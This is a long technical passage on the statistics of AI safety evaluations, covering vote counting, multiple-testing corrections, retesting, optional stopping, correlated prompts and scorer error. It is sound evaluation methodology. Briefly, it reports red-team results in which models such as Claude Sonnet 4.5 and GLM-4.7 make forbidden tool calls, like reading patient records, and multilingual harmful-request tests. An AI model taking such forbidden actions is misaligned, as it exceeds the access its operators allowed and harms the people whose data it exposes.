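Researchers who summarise scientific studies have long known the same kind of rule, which Light and Smith described in 1971 and which became known as vote counting. Viechtbauer (2016) sets out the conventional steps in a talk on meta-analysis, the statistical combination of studies. The reviewer collects all the relevant studies, sorts them into those that are significant in one direction, significant in the other, or not significant, and takes the result of the largest group as the conclusion.

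Hedges and Olkin showed in 1980 that with vote counting, "more evidence can lead to poorer decisions" (*Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, a 2008 review of Olkin's work). According to the summary in Song and Tseng's *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis* (2014), the power of vote counting falls to zero when many studies of moderate effects are combined. The share of significant studies settles at the power of a single study, just as the share of passing batches settles at q. If a single study has less than a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, a large enough collection of such studies will almost never have a majority of significant results.

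Power below 50% is common in some fields. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, examined 38 papers on whether people who are more aware of their situation perform better. The median sample size was 24, and the average correlation across the reported results was 0.29. A study of that size detects a correlation of that strength 41% of the time. If ten independent studies each had this power, most of them would find a significant result about 18% of the time. With 100 studies, that chance falls to about 3%, even though the effect is real in every one.

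The *Cochrane Handbook*, the standard guide to reviews of medical research, therefore calls vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable" in its chapter on alternatives to meta-analysis, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024). In McKenzie and Brennan's example, two studies estimate the same effect but only the larger study's result is significant, so a vote count would record one study with a benefit and one without. They also note that the loss of power does not occur when studies are large and effects are at least moderate, since most individual studies then reach significance.

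The proof carries over to batches in that whenever a rule compares a share of yes-or-no results with a fixed percentage, more data makes the verdict more certain but not more correct. The 95.5% model, which almost never passes an 80% requirement with 1,000 batches, is like a real effect that most studies are too small to detect.

Vote counting in research usually errs in the other direction, though, by missing real effects. A study counts as a vote only if its result is significant, which happens by chance about 5% of the time in a one-sided test when there is no effect. Six or more of ten independent studies would reach significance by chance about three times in a million. A batch counts as a vote if it scores 95%, which a model at the bar does 74% of the time, so the errors from requiring a majority of batches are mostly false certificates.

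A developer would reproduce the researchers' problem only if they required each batch to prove the safety claim by itself. At 95% confidence, each batch would need at least 59 prompts, all with safe responses. A model that responds safely to 98% of prompts would meet this requirement in about 30% of batches, so it would pass six or more of ten batches only 5% of the time, even after being tested on 590 prompts. More batches would lower that chance further.

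McKenzie and Brennan do accept a method closer to the batch count, which ignores significance and records only whether each study's estimate favours the treatment. If the treatment has no effect, about half of the estimates should fall on each side, so the reviewer can use a sign test to compare the share of favourable estimates with 50%. A model exactly at the bar scores below 19 in 26% of its batches, exactly 19 in 38% and 20 in 36%. The counting rule treats the ties at 19 as passes, so this model passes 73.6% of its batches. The right comparison for a developer's share of passing batches is therefore with 73.6%, not 50%, and calibrating k amounts to making that comparison.

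Even this acceptable form is a fallback for reviewers who cannot get better data, for example because the original papers report only the direction of an effect. The developer in the running example has the score of every batch and the result of every prompt. McKenzie and Brennan also warn that reviewers often count votes without realizing it, by writing phrases such as "the majority of studies".

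Some other objections to vote counting depend on how the developer sets up the batches. Bakdash and colleagues object that a small study gets the same vote as a large one. This is harmless when every batch has 20 prompts, but not if a developer counts batches of 20 and 200 equally. They also object that a study with a p-value of 0.049 gets a vote and one with 0.051 does not. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect.) The same objection applies to batches with 19 and 18 safe responses, because the first passes and the second fails.

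Song and Tseng calibrate vote counting to find genes whose activity differs between two groups, such as patients and healthy people, in most of the available studies. They fix a number of studies, r, and look at the rth smallest p-value, whereas ordinary vote counting fixes the significance level and counts the studies that reach it. If a gene's activity doesn't differ in any of K independent studies, the rth smallest p-value follows a beta distribution with parameters r and K − r + 1, so they can calculate how likely a value that small is to arise by chance. For batches, this means fixing k and adjusting the score each batch needs. Requiring every study to have a small p-value is the special case r = K.

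One of their examples is a gene with p-values of 0.15 in four studies and 0.9 in a fifth. None of the five is significant at the usual 5% level, so a conventional vote count finds nothing. The chance that at least four of five p-values would be 0.15 or lower if the gene had no effect is

5 · 0.15⁴ · 0.85 + 0.15⁵ = 0.002,

which is strong evidence that something is there. Requiring all five to be small would miss the gene, because its largest p-value is 0.9 and the chance that all five are at or below that is 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

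Song and Tseng also simulated ten studies of 10,000 genes, of which 1,000 had a real difference in at least one study, and looked for genes with a difference in six or more studies. Their calibrated method found 620 genes on average, while ordinary vote counting found 234. In real data on depression and diabetes, vote counting found no genes, while the calibrated rule that every study must have a small p-value found 310 for depression and 85 for diabetes.

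The calibrated method found more genes in the simulation, but about 18% of the genes it found had a difference in fewer than six studies. Song and Tseng trace this to the null hypothesis, under which the gene has no effect in any study. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the gene has an effect in at least one study, not in six. The calibrated batch count has a similar limitation if batches come from different populations. Its 4.7% error rate assumes that every batch has a true pass rate of 95%, so ten passing batches do not prove that each population meets the safety threshold.

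## Many batches, many properties and repeated attempts

The error rate of a set of tests depends on what the developer claims when the tests pass. Suppose a developer uses each of its ten batches to test a different property, such as refusing to help with fraud or keeping personal data private. If all ten batches pass, it claims that the model meets the 95% bar on every property. A model that never fails on nine of the properties but responds safely only 90% of the time on the tenth will pass all ten batches 39% of the time.

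### One pass is enough, or every test must pass

Errors accumulate fastest when a single passing batch is enough. A model with a true pass rate of 90% passes at least one of five batches 92% of the time, and at least one of ten more than 99% of the time. Making each test valid by itself slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it. If each of m independent tests has a 5% chance of certifying a model at the bar, the chance that at least one of them does is

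1 − 0.95ᵐ,

which is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty.

If the model must pass every test, errors don't accumulate across tests. The claim is that the model meets the bar on all m properties, and the null hypothesis is that it misses the bar on at least one. Suppose it misses the bar on privacy. The developer makes a false claim only if the model passes the privacy test and all the others. That can't happen more often than passing the privacy test alone, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each test can therefore keep its full 5% error allowance, however many tests there are and however their results are correlated. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger applied it in 1982 to products that have to meet several quality standards at once.

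The argument works only if each test is valid on its own. A batch of 20 prompts with 19 required passes is not a valid test, because a model exactly at the threshold passes it 74% of the time. One valid test uses 200 prompts and allows at most four unsafe responses, which a model at the threshold achieves 2.6% of the time.

Requiring every test to pass lowers power. A model with a true pass rate of 99% passes the 200-prompt test about 95% of the time, but twenty independent tests with 95% power all pass only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time, so most good models would fail. The developer can fix this by using more prompts. With 300 per property and up to eight unsafe responses allowed, the 99% model passes each test 99.6% of the time and all twenty 93% of the time, while the chance of false certification on any one test is 3.4%.

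### Separate claims about each property

A developer may prefer to report which properties the model meets instead of making one claim about all of them. Suppose the developer tests six properties with 200 new prompts each. The p-value for a property is the chance that a model exactly at the 95% bar would do at least as well as the tested model did.

| Property | Unsafe responses out of 200 | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
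|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Weapons | 2 | 0.0023 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Fraud | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Privacy | 4 | 0.0264 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Malware | 6 | 0.1237 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Harassment | 9 | 0.4547 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, the developer would certify the first four properties, since their p-values are below 0.05. The Bonferroni procedure divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0083 and certifies only self-harm and weapons. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false certification among the six, at or below 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the six separate error rates.

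Holm's procedure also controls the family-wise error rate but can certify more properties. The developer sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here the procedure also certifies fraud and stops at privacy. To see why the looser thresholds are safe, suppose that b of the properties are really below the bar. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has not yet tested any of the others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/b. The chance that any of the b properties gets a p-value that small is at most 5%.

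*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's procedure to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of the three would have been significant if tested alone (p between roughly 0.02 and 0.03 by the normal approximation). Chandrahas had only the models' overall scores. Results for each question would have allowed a more sensitive test, which would probably have left at most three gaps non-significant.

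The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of issued certificates that are false. The developer finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is at or below its threshold and certifies every property up to that point, which in this example adds privacy. This guarantee is weaker than control of the family-wise error rate. If a developer tests hundreds of narrow properties and certifies 100 of them, a 5% false discovery rate allows about five false certificates on average, whereas a 5% family-wise error rate means a 95% chance of none. The weaker guarantee is good enough for deciding which kinds of harm need more work, but not for certificates that users will rely on one at a time.

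Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several dangerous capabilities together. The Simes test uses the same thresholds as Benjamini-Hochberg, but tests only whether the model meets the bar on at least one property. The result is positive if any p-value in the sorted list is at or below its threshold. Suppose the model had given four unsafe responses on each of the six properties, so that every p-value was 0.026. Bonferroni would not show that the model meets the bar on any property, but Simes would show that it does on at least one, because the last p-value is below its threshold of 0.05. Simes requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways, whereas Bonferroni and Holm work under any dependence.

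With those six results, Holm would certify none of the properties, since 0.026 is above 0.0083. The intersection-union test would certify all six, since each p-value is below 0.05. Both verdicts are valid. A developer who uses the intersection-union test can't claim any of the properties if a single test fails, but can run each test at the full 5% level. The developer has to choose the procedure before seeing the results.

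### At least r of m properties

Between "at least one" and "all" lies the claim that the model meets the bar on at least r of m properties. Benjamini and Heller described tests for such claims in 2008 and called the null hypothesis a partial conjunction. In a simple version of their test, the developer sorts the p-values and makes the claim if the rth smallest is at or below

0.05 / (m − r + 1).

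In the table, the third p-value, 0.0090, is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the developer can claim that the model meets the bar on at least three of the six properties. The fourth, 0.0264, is above 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so the developer can't claim four.

The divisor comes from the hardest case to detect. If the claim of four is false, the model may still be perfect on three properties, and the false claim can then be made if just one of the other three gets a small p-value by luck. Dividing 5% by three covers that case. Setting r to 1 gives the Bonferroni threshold, and setting it to m gives the intersection-union test.

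A claim about how many properties a model meets does not identify which ones. It might suit a developer who tests one behaviour in thirty languages and wants to show that it holds in most of them. It is a poor basis for release if each property concerns a different harm, because the model could fail on the most serious one.

### Unreported attempts

All of these corrections depend on the number of tests, and readers of a safety report see only the tests that the developer chose to include. Chandrahas corrects for all 36 comparisons, not just the eight gaps of interest, because unreported comparisons still count toward the number of tests.

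Rerunning a failed batch is the simplest way to hide a test. If the developer requires all ten batches to pass but reruns each failed batch once without disclosing it, the false certification rate at the bar rises from 4.7% to 49%, while the report still shows ten batches and ten passes. Allowing up to two reruns per batch raises the rate to 83%.

Choosing the best of several candidates has a similar effect. Arawjo describes a developer who has eight models and five prompts and must pick the best combination using only 30 test items. If all 40 combinations had a true pass rate of 90% and failed independently, at least one would get a perfect score 82% of the time. An exact 95% lower bound from that score would be 90.5%, which is above the true rate. In practice the combinations would tend to fail on the same items, which makes a lucky perfect score less likely, but the best score would still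 usually overstate the winner's true pass rate. The same applies to a developer who saves many checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training) and reports the safest.

Developers can also select the scorer. Arawjo notes that tools for building AI judges rarely separate the human labels used to adjust the judge from those used to check it. A judge adjusted to match a set of labels will match them better than it matches new ones, so error rates measured on those labels will be too low, and any correction based on them will be too small.

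Tuning on the test set does the most damage because nothing limits how far it can inflate the score. A developer who reads the failures, rewrites the model's instructions and runs the same 200 prompts again will see the score rise, whether or not the model has improved on other prompts. In the extreme case, a filter that blocks exactly those 200 prompts would raise the score to 100% and leave the true pass rate almost unchanged.

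### Stopping when ahead

A developer may also keep drawing batches until the results look good. Suppose it stops as soon as more batches have passed than failed. If each batch passes with probability q, and q is below one half, the chance that this ever happens is

q / (1 − q).

For a model with a true pass rate of 90%, q is 0.39 and the chance is 64%, compared with 15% if the developer had fixed the number of batches at ten and required six to pass. For any model with a true pass rate above 91.7%, q is more than one half, so the passes are certain to outnumber the failures eventually.

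A valid significance test doesn't remove the problem if the developer applies it repeatedly. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published exact error rates for repeated testing in 1969. In one of their cases, the true success rate is 50%, and the tester checks after every observation and announces a difference from 50% as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) reproduced their table with 10,000 simulations per entry. The false positive rate was about 17% by the 50th observation, 23% by the 100th and 26% by the 150th.

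Fewer checks inflate the error rate less. In simulated cancer trials with no real difference between treatments, Skovlund (1998) found in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* that up to five uncorrected checks raised the error rate from 5% to about 14%. McPherson's 1974 note, discussed by Gluud and Thorlund (2025) in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, gave a rate of nearly 20% for ten checks. Ten independent tests would give 40%, but each check reuses all the earlier data, so the checks often agree. For the same reason, McPherson could restore the overall 5% by testing at 1.07% each time, about twice the 0.5% that a Bonferroni correction would require.

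In the running example, a developer might apply the exact test to all the responses so far after each batch, and certify the model the first time the lower bound reaches 95%. The first two checks cannot succeed, because even 40 safe responses are too few. Over ten batches, a model whose true rate of safe responses is exactly 95% is still certified about 9% of the time. To stop early and keep the promised error rate, the developer needs a test designed for repeated checks. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes such tests.

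### How drug regulators dealt with retesting

Drug manufacturers test samples from each production lot before they sell it, and the lot fails if it doesn't meet its specification, for example 90% to 110% of the labelled strength. In the early 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accused Barr Laboratories of discarding failing results after a retest passed. The government argued that a lot with one failing result fails unless the company can show that the result was invalid, while Barr argued that the lot fails only if further tests confirm the result.

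The US District Court for the District of New Jersey accepted neither view in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993). It called the government's position extreme. Under that position, one bad tablet in a million tested would condemn a lot. But the court ruled that a company can't justify releasing a lot when only 50% or 66% of its tests pass, and that retesting can't go on indefinitely, so a company must decide in advance when testing ends.

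Whether a retest is legitimate depends on why the drug failed the first test. If an investigation finds that the analyst made a mistake, such as a wrong calculation, the retest replaces the original result. If the investigation finds no cause, the company may retest more extensively to learn whether the first result was a fluke. If the fault was in manufacturing, the first result was genuine and more testing can't improve the drug.

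Citing an FDA inspector's testimony, the court wrote that seven passes out of eight might be enough to outweigh one unexplained failure, but three out of four or five out of six would not. Seven out of eight is very weak evidence about a pass rate, with a 95% lower bound of only 53%. This standard makes more sense for a drug assay, which measures strength on a continuous scale in material that should be uniform, so repeated measurements can expose an error in one of them.

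The court was stricter about studies that use past lots to show that a manufacturing process is reliable. Such a study must cover every lot made by that process in the chosen period, and the company must explain any gap. A failing result stays in the data if the company's only grounds for dismissing it are passing retests. The court found five lots too few and advised companies to aim for 20 to 30. These rules would be easy to apply to model testing. A developer could number every batch it draws, publish the full list and give a reason for each one it excludes.

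The ruling changed how the FDA inspected laboratories, and the agency incorporated parts of it into its inspection guide, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. Pink Sheet also reported that a later consent order made Barr report every failing result on the products it reintroduced, except documented laboratory errors. An article in the trade magazine BioPharm International condemned testing a lot repeatedly until it passes, but argued that the court and the FDA had turned a minor quality control problem into a major one.

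The FDA's current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), calls the practice "testing into compliance" and describes it as unscientific. Companies should fix the maximum number of retests beforehand and not adjust it to suit the results. If they find no laboratory error, they have no scientific basis for discarding the first result, and they should report every result. The guidance still leaves room for judgement. In one example, the first measurement is 89.5%, below the 90% limit, seven retests are between 98.8% and 99.1%, and nothing in the laboratory or production records explains the difference. After a full investigation, the company might reasonably release the lot.

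The seven retests in that example suggest that the first measurement was wrong. An unsafe response from a language model, by contrast, is something the model really did. If the model refuses the same request seven times afterwards, the first response still counts as one failure in eight. A developer has a good reason to repeat a trial only if something other than the model went wrong, such as a lost connection or a scorer that misread a refusal. The developer should check the passes for such errors too, because reviewing only the failures would correct the errors that lower the score and leave those that raise it.

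### Improving a model and testing it again

Developers can fairly reply that repeated testing is how they make models safer. They find a failure, retrain the model and test again, so the failure was in a model that no longer exists. Similarly, drug regulations let a manufacturer reprocess a rejected lot and sell it if it then meets the standards. In the Barr ruling, the court allowed occasional remixing of a faulty blend but warned that needing it often suggests that the process is unsound and casts doubt on the lots that passed the first time.

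The reply justifies discarding old results after a real change to the model. It doesn't justify testing the new version on the old prompts, because the developer may have fixed the model's behavior on those prompts and little else. Using new prompts for every version solves that problem, but repeated attempts can still produce a pass by chance. If a developer tries twenty versions, all exactly at the bar, and gives each a valid test on new prompts, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

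A fresh final sample deals with both problems. The developer can use its development prompts as often as it likes to compare checkpoints, rewrite instructions and adjust the scorer. It then freezes one version and the scoring rule, draws prompts that were not used in any of those decisions, and tests once. Since the final prompts did not influence the choice of version, a version at or below the threshold passes at most 5% of the time, no matter how many others came before it.

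If the frozen version fails and the developer tests a new version on another final sample, each further attempt adds to the chance of a false certification. The developer can plan for this by dividing the error allowance among the attempts in advance. With five attempts at 1% each, the chance of any false certification stays at or below 5%, but the shortest test at the 95% bar grows from 59 safe responses in a row to 90. A model that responds safely 99% of the time has a 40% chance of passing the longer test, down from 55%. The developer can raise that chance by paying for a larger sample and allowing a few failures. Each attempt also uses up a set of prompts, which is expensive if experts have to write them.

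## When batches are correlated, unlike or unrepresentative

A test's stated error rate holds only if the responses are independent, come from the population the safety claim covers, and are scored correctly. Real safety tests often violate all three conditions, and running more batches does not always help.

### Responses that are not separate evidence

Two responses are independent if learning that one was safe doesn't change the chance that the other was. Responses to prompts built from one template aren't independent. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) turned 200 harmful requests into 216,486 test prompts in 60 languages. A language model replaced the harmful words in each request with labelled blanks, translated the result and wrote two paraphrases. It then filled the blanks in each of the three versions in five ways, which gave up to 15 harmful variants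 per request in each language. A model that refuses one of the 15 will probably refuse the others, because they ask for similar things in similar words.

Repeated runs of one prompt are even more alike. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how much chance enters the model's choice of words). For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, an AI judge labelled 83.1% of the responses as refusals. If the runs had been independent, about 2.5% of the prompts would have produced 20 refusals in a row, but 68% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times.

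Using one judge for everything correlates errors across all batches. If the judge mistakes polite half-answers for refusals, it will do so in every batch, so their scores will agree but all be too high.

### The design effect

The within-batch correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results in a batch are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always identical. Score each response as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. Each score then has variance p(1 − p), and any two scores from the same batch have covariance ρ · p(1 − p). The variance of a batch total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which comes to

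n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the m batches are independent of one another, the variance of the overall pass rate is therefore

p(1 − p)/(mn) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance that mn independent responses would have, and the factor in brackets is the design effect. With batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 · 0.05 = 1.95, so the developer's 200 results are as informative about the average as 200/1.95, or about 103, independent ones.

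A correlation of 0.05 is easy to overlook. At an average pass rate of 95%, it means the batches' underlying pass rates have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Larger batches help little, because ten batches of 200 are equivalent to only 183 independent responses, and ten batches of any size cannot exceed the equivalent of m/ρ = 10/0.05 = 200. Spreading the original 200 responses over 100 batches of two would make them equivalent to 190. If a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, running ten prompts 20 times each gives only ten independent results.

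### Three ways to allow for clusters

A clustered standard error corrects the margin of error on the overall average. Evan Miller recommended it for model evaluations in a paper that Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarises. For m batches of equal size, with p̂ⱼ for the pass rate in batch j and p̂ for the overall pass rate, it is

SE = √[ Σ (p̂ⱼ − p̂)² / (m(m − 1)) ].

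The formula uses only the batch averages, so correlation inside a batch does not affect it. Suppose there are ten batches of 20 responses, and every response is safe in nine of them but only 12 are safe in the tenth. The overall pass rate is 96%, with an ordinary standard error of 1.4 percentage points and a clustered standard error of 4.0. Anthropic reports that clustered standard errors on popular evaluations can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones.

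The clusters must match the way the prompts were chosen, regardless of how the prompts were later split into batches. If several reading questions share a passage, the passage is the cluster. In a safety test built from templates, each template is a cluster. Clustered standard errors also require a fair number of clusters, and ten is few. If all ten batches are perfect, the clustered standard error is zero, as is the ordinary one.

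The beta-binomial model also describes the variation between batches. Each batch has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the number of safe responses in the batch is binomial given that rate. The average pass rate is a/(a + b), and the within-batch correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). Fitting the model estimates both.

The beta-binomial model also lets us recalculate error rates. The table gives the chance that a model with an average pass rate of exactly 95% passes each of two tests that are valid when responses are independent. One requires at least 19 safe responses in each of the ten batches, and the other allows at most four unsafe responses among all 200.

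| Within-batch correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | All ten batches pass | At most 4 unsafe in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 200 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 103 | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 69 | 6.7% | 13.7% |
| 0.20 | 4.80 | 42 | 10.7% | 22.6% |

Correlation within batches affects the batch count less than the total. At a correlation of 0.05, the batch count's false certification rate barely exceeds 5%, while the total's rate more than triples. The correlation concentrates unsafe responses in fewer batches, but this only raises the chance that a single batch passes from 73.6% to 74.4%, and the batches remain independent of one another. The batch count loses this advantage if the developer splits prompts from the same template across batches, because the batches are then correlated too.

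Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, apply the beta-binomial model to individual prompts, giving each prompt its own success rate, θ. They use it to estimate the chance that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same prompt, which is the average of θᵏ over prompts. For safety, this would be the chance that a prompt draws out no unsafe response in k attempts. That chance depends on how success rates vary between prompts as well as on their average. If every prompt has a 95% success rate, 20 attempts at a prompt are all safe 36% of the time. If the model always answers 95% of prompts safely and never answers the other 5% safely, the average is still 95%, but 20 attempts are all safe for 95% of prompts.

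A tester who has run each prompt only five times can't observe how it performs over 60 attempts. Raising each prompt's observed pass rate to the 60th power overstates reliability, because a prompt with five passes out of five counts as perfect. Tironi and colleagues checked their method against 80 recorded attempts per question. On a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions, it cut the average error in two measures of performance over 60 attempts from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. With only about 30 competition mathematics problems, the errors were larger and the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Direct counting was more accurate once the number of attempts reached k. Their data cover reasoning questions, not safety prompts, and the method still assumes that runs of the same prompt are independent given θ.

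Multilevel models can also take account of topics, languages and other features of the prompts. A simple one gives each prompt i its own offset on a log-odds scale:

ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = β + uᵢ,

where β describes a typical prompt and the offsets uᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses prompt offsets of this kind so that repeated answers to one prompt don't count as fresh evidence.

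Keller and colleagues demonstrate these statistical models in NIST's February 2026 report AI 800-3. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the analysis covered 22 language models on three benchmarks. A simple average gives a valid margin of error for performance on the broader population of questions, but the multilevel model gives a narrower one if its assumptions hold. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the tables than on the logic tasks, but their performance varied more from question to question.

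Converting β into a percentage gives the pass rate on a typical prompt, which can be higher than the average pass rate, p. With β = 4 and σ = 2, a typical prompt has a pass rate of 98.2%, but the average over all prompts is 93.2%, so a developer who relied on the first figure would certify a model below the bar. The multilevel model's extra precision also comes from its assumptions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of factual accuracy between human reviewers and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.046 when the analysis averaged results within each scientific paper, and below 0.001 with a multilevel model. The multilevel model here assumes that offsets are normally distributed, which is a poor description of an AI model that is safe on nearly every prompt and fails completely on a few.

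### How much repeated runs add

Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B, a single run of a prompt agreed with the majority label from 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Across the four models, between 18% and 28% of prompts received at least two different labels over the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and to inconsistent judging.

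Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten when results from several temperatures are combined. This advice suits a tester who wants to label each prompt correctly, but it matters less for estimating p. Unusual single-run results average out across prompts, and one run on each of many randomly chosen prompts gives an unbiased estimate. Labeling each prompt by majority can even mislead, since a prompt that draws an unsafe response in nine of 20 runs counts as safe.

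With a budget of 200 responses, a developer who wants the average should generally use 200 different prompts. If the correlation between runs of a prompt is 0.5, running 20 prompts ten times each gives only about as much information as 36 independent responses. Extra runs of the same prompt do help find unstable prompts. In Larsen's data, instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of those 112 prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. The categories come from keyword matching, and the four models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters).

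Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how removing repeated runs affects a set of significance tests. They gave six large models simulated tools and tried to make them take forbidden actions, such as reading patient records, under three versions of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A model passed if it attempted no forbidden tool call. They ran every configuration three times and, for each model, compared the pass rates under each pair of system prompts. Sixteen of the 18 comparisons were significant after a Bonferroni correction.

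Each comparison used about 252 results per system prompt and treated them all as independent. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore repeated the tests on 100 random selections of one run per configuration, about 84 results each. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons remained significant, and the three that didn't had the smallest differences.

Keeping one run in three is a severe check because it assumes the other two add no information, which would be true only if the correlation between runs were 1. Some of the three lost results may therefore be real differences that the smaller sample could not detect. However, the check removed the dependence between runs but not between wordings, since the 84 results came from 42 scenarios in two wordings each.

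### The case for separate batches

A developer can also create differences between batches deliberately, by giving each batch its own domain, such as fraud, self-harm or privacy. The earlier model, which was safe 99% of the time in nine domains and 60% in the tenth, averages 95.1%, so any valid test of the average will certify it with enough prompts.

A rule that requires every batch to pass rejects this model almost every time, because a domain with a true pass rate of 60% gets 19 or more safe responses out of 20 only about once in 1,900 batches. If only eight of the ten batches must pass, the model passes 99% of the time, because its nine good domains usually supply the eight passes.

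An average well above the threshold can still hide a bad domain. If the tenth domain has a pass rate of 80%, the average is 97.1%. A valid test of the average that uses 100 prompts per domain and allows at most 38 unsafe responses among the 1,000 certifies the model about 97% of the time. If each domain instead has its own batch of only 20 prompts, the 80% domain fails its batch 93% of the time.

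Differences this large occur in practice. In tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the neutral system prompt avoided forbidden tool calls 80% of the time on average. Its rate was 98% in employment scenarios but 49% in managing computer infrastructure. GLM-4.7 ranged from 51% in employment to 2% in education.

Failure rates can differ just as much between languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3.1 32B the 200 original English requests, it produced no unsafe answers, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate on such requests below about 1.5%. On the translated variants, it gave unsafe answers 13.7% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, so no fixed adjustment to the English score would predict the scores in other languages. Testing Olmo with a batch in each language would have revealed the problem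 that ten English batches would all have missed.

Separate batches are therefore better when a safety claim covers every domain. But batches of 20 catch only the worst domains. A domain at 90% still passes its batch 39% of the time, so certifying each domain properly requires a valid test with its own minimum.

The number of prompts needed to test every domain depends on how much the domains overlap, which Wu and colleagues measure with a quantity called the χ²-radius, V. V is small if one shared pool of prompts can represent every domain. The tester draws from the pool and, for each domain, gives more weight to the prompts that are more common in that domain. The number of prompts needed grows with 1 + V, which is 1 for ten identical domains and 10 for ten domains with no prompts in common.

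### The share of domains that meet the bar

When each batch covers a different domain, the number of passing batches is evidence about the share of domains in which the model meets the bar, not about p. That share can differ greatly from p. The model with one bad domain averages 95.1% and meets the bar in 90% of its domains, while a model at 94% in every domain has nearly the same average but meets the bar in none.

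The share of passing batches also doesn't directly measure the share of domains where the model meets the bar. Suppose the true pass rate is 99% in half of all domains and 90% in the other half. With one batch of 20 per domain, 98.3% of batches pass in the first half and 39.2% in the second, so about 69% of all batches pass even though the model meets the bar in only half of the domains.

The claim also needs an uncertainty range, which depends on how the developer chose the domains. If the ten domains are the complete list, the range only has to account for errors in the verdicts. If they are a random sample from a longer list, such as ten of the 60 languages a model supports, each domain is one trial and the sample size is m rather than mn.

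Suppose the developer tests each of the ten domains so thoroughly that every verdict is certain. If the model meets the bar in nine, the exact 95% lower bound on the share of all domains where it does so is 61%. If it meets the bar in all ten, the bound is 74%. (These figures assume the longer list is very large, and a list of 60 would give slightly higher bounds.) To show with 95% confidence that a model meets the bar in at least 95% of domains, the developer would have to sample 59 domains and find no failures, however many prompts it used in each.

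### Scorer error

A developer who knows the scorer's true positive rate (TPR, or sensitivity) and false positive rate (FPR, or one minus its specificity) can correct for its mistakes by reversing the earlier formula for the recorded failure rate:

true failure rate = (recorded failure rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the scorer catches 60% of unsafe responses, wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and records a failure rate of 4.5%. The recorded pass rate of 95.5% is above the bar. The corrected failure rate is 0.035/0.59 = 5.9%, which gives a pass rate of 94.1%, below the bar.

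The correction divides by 0.59, which also makes the margin of error 1.7 times as wide, so the developer needs almost three times as many responses to restore the original margin. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives a similar rule for tools that inspect a model's internals. It defines "probe quality" as the tool's accuracy on dangerous inputs plus its accuracy on the rest, minus one. The sample size in the guarantee grows with the inverse square of that quality. A scorer that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often has a quality of zero, and its results are uninformative however much data the developer collects.

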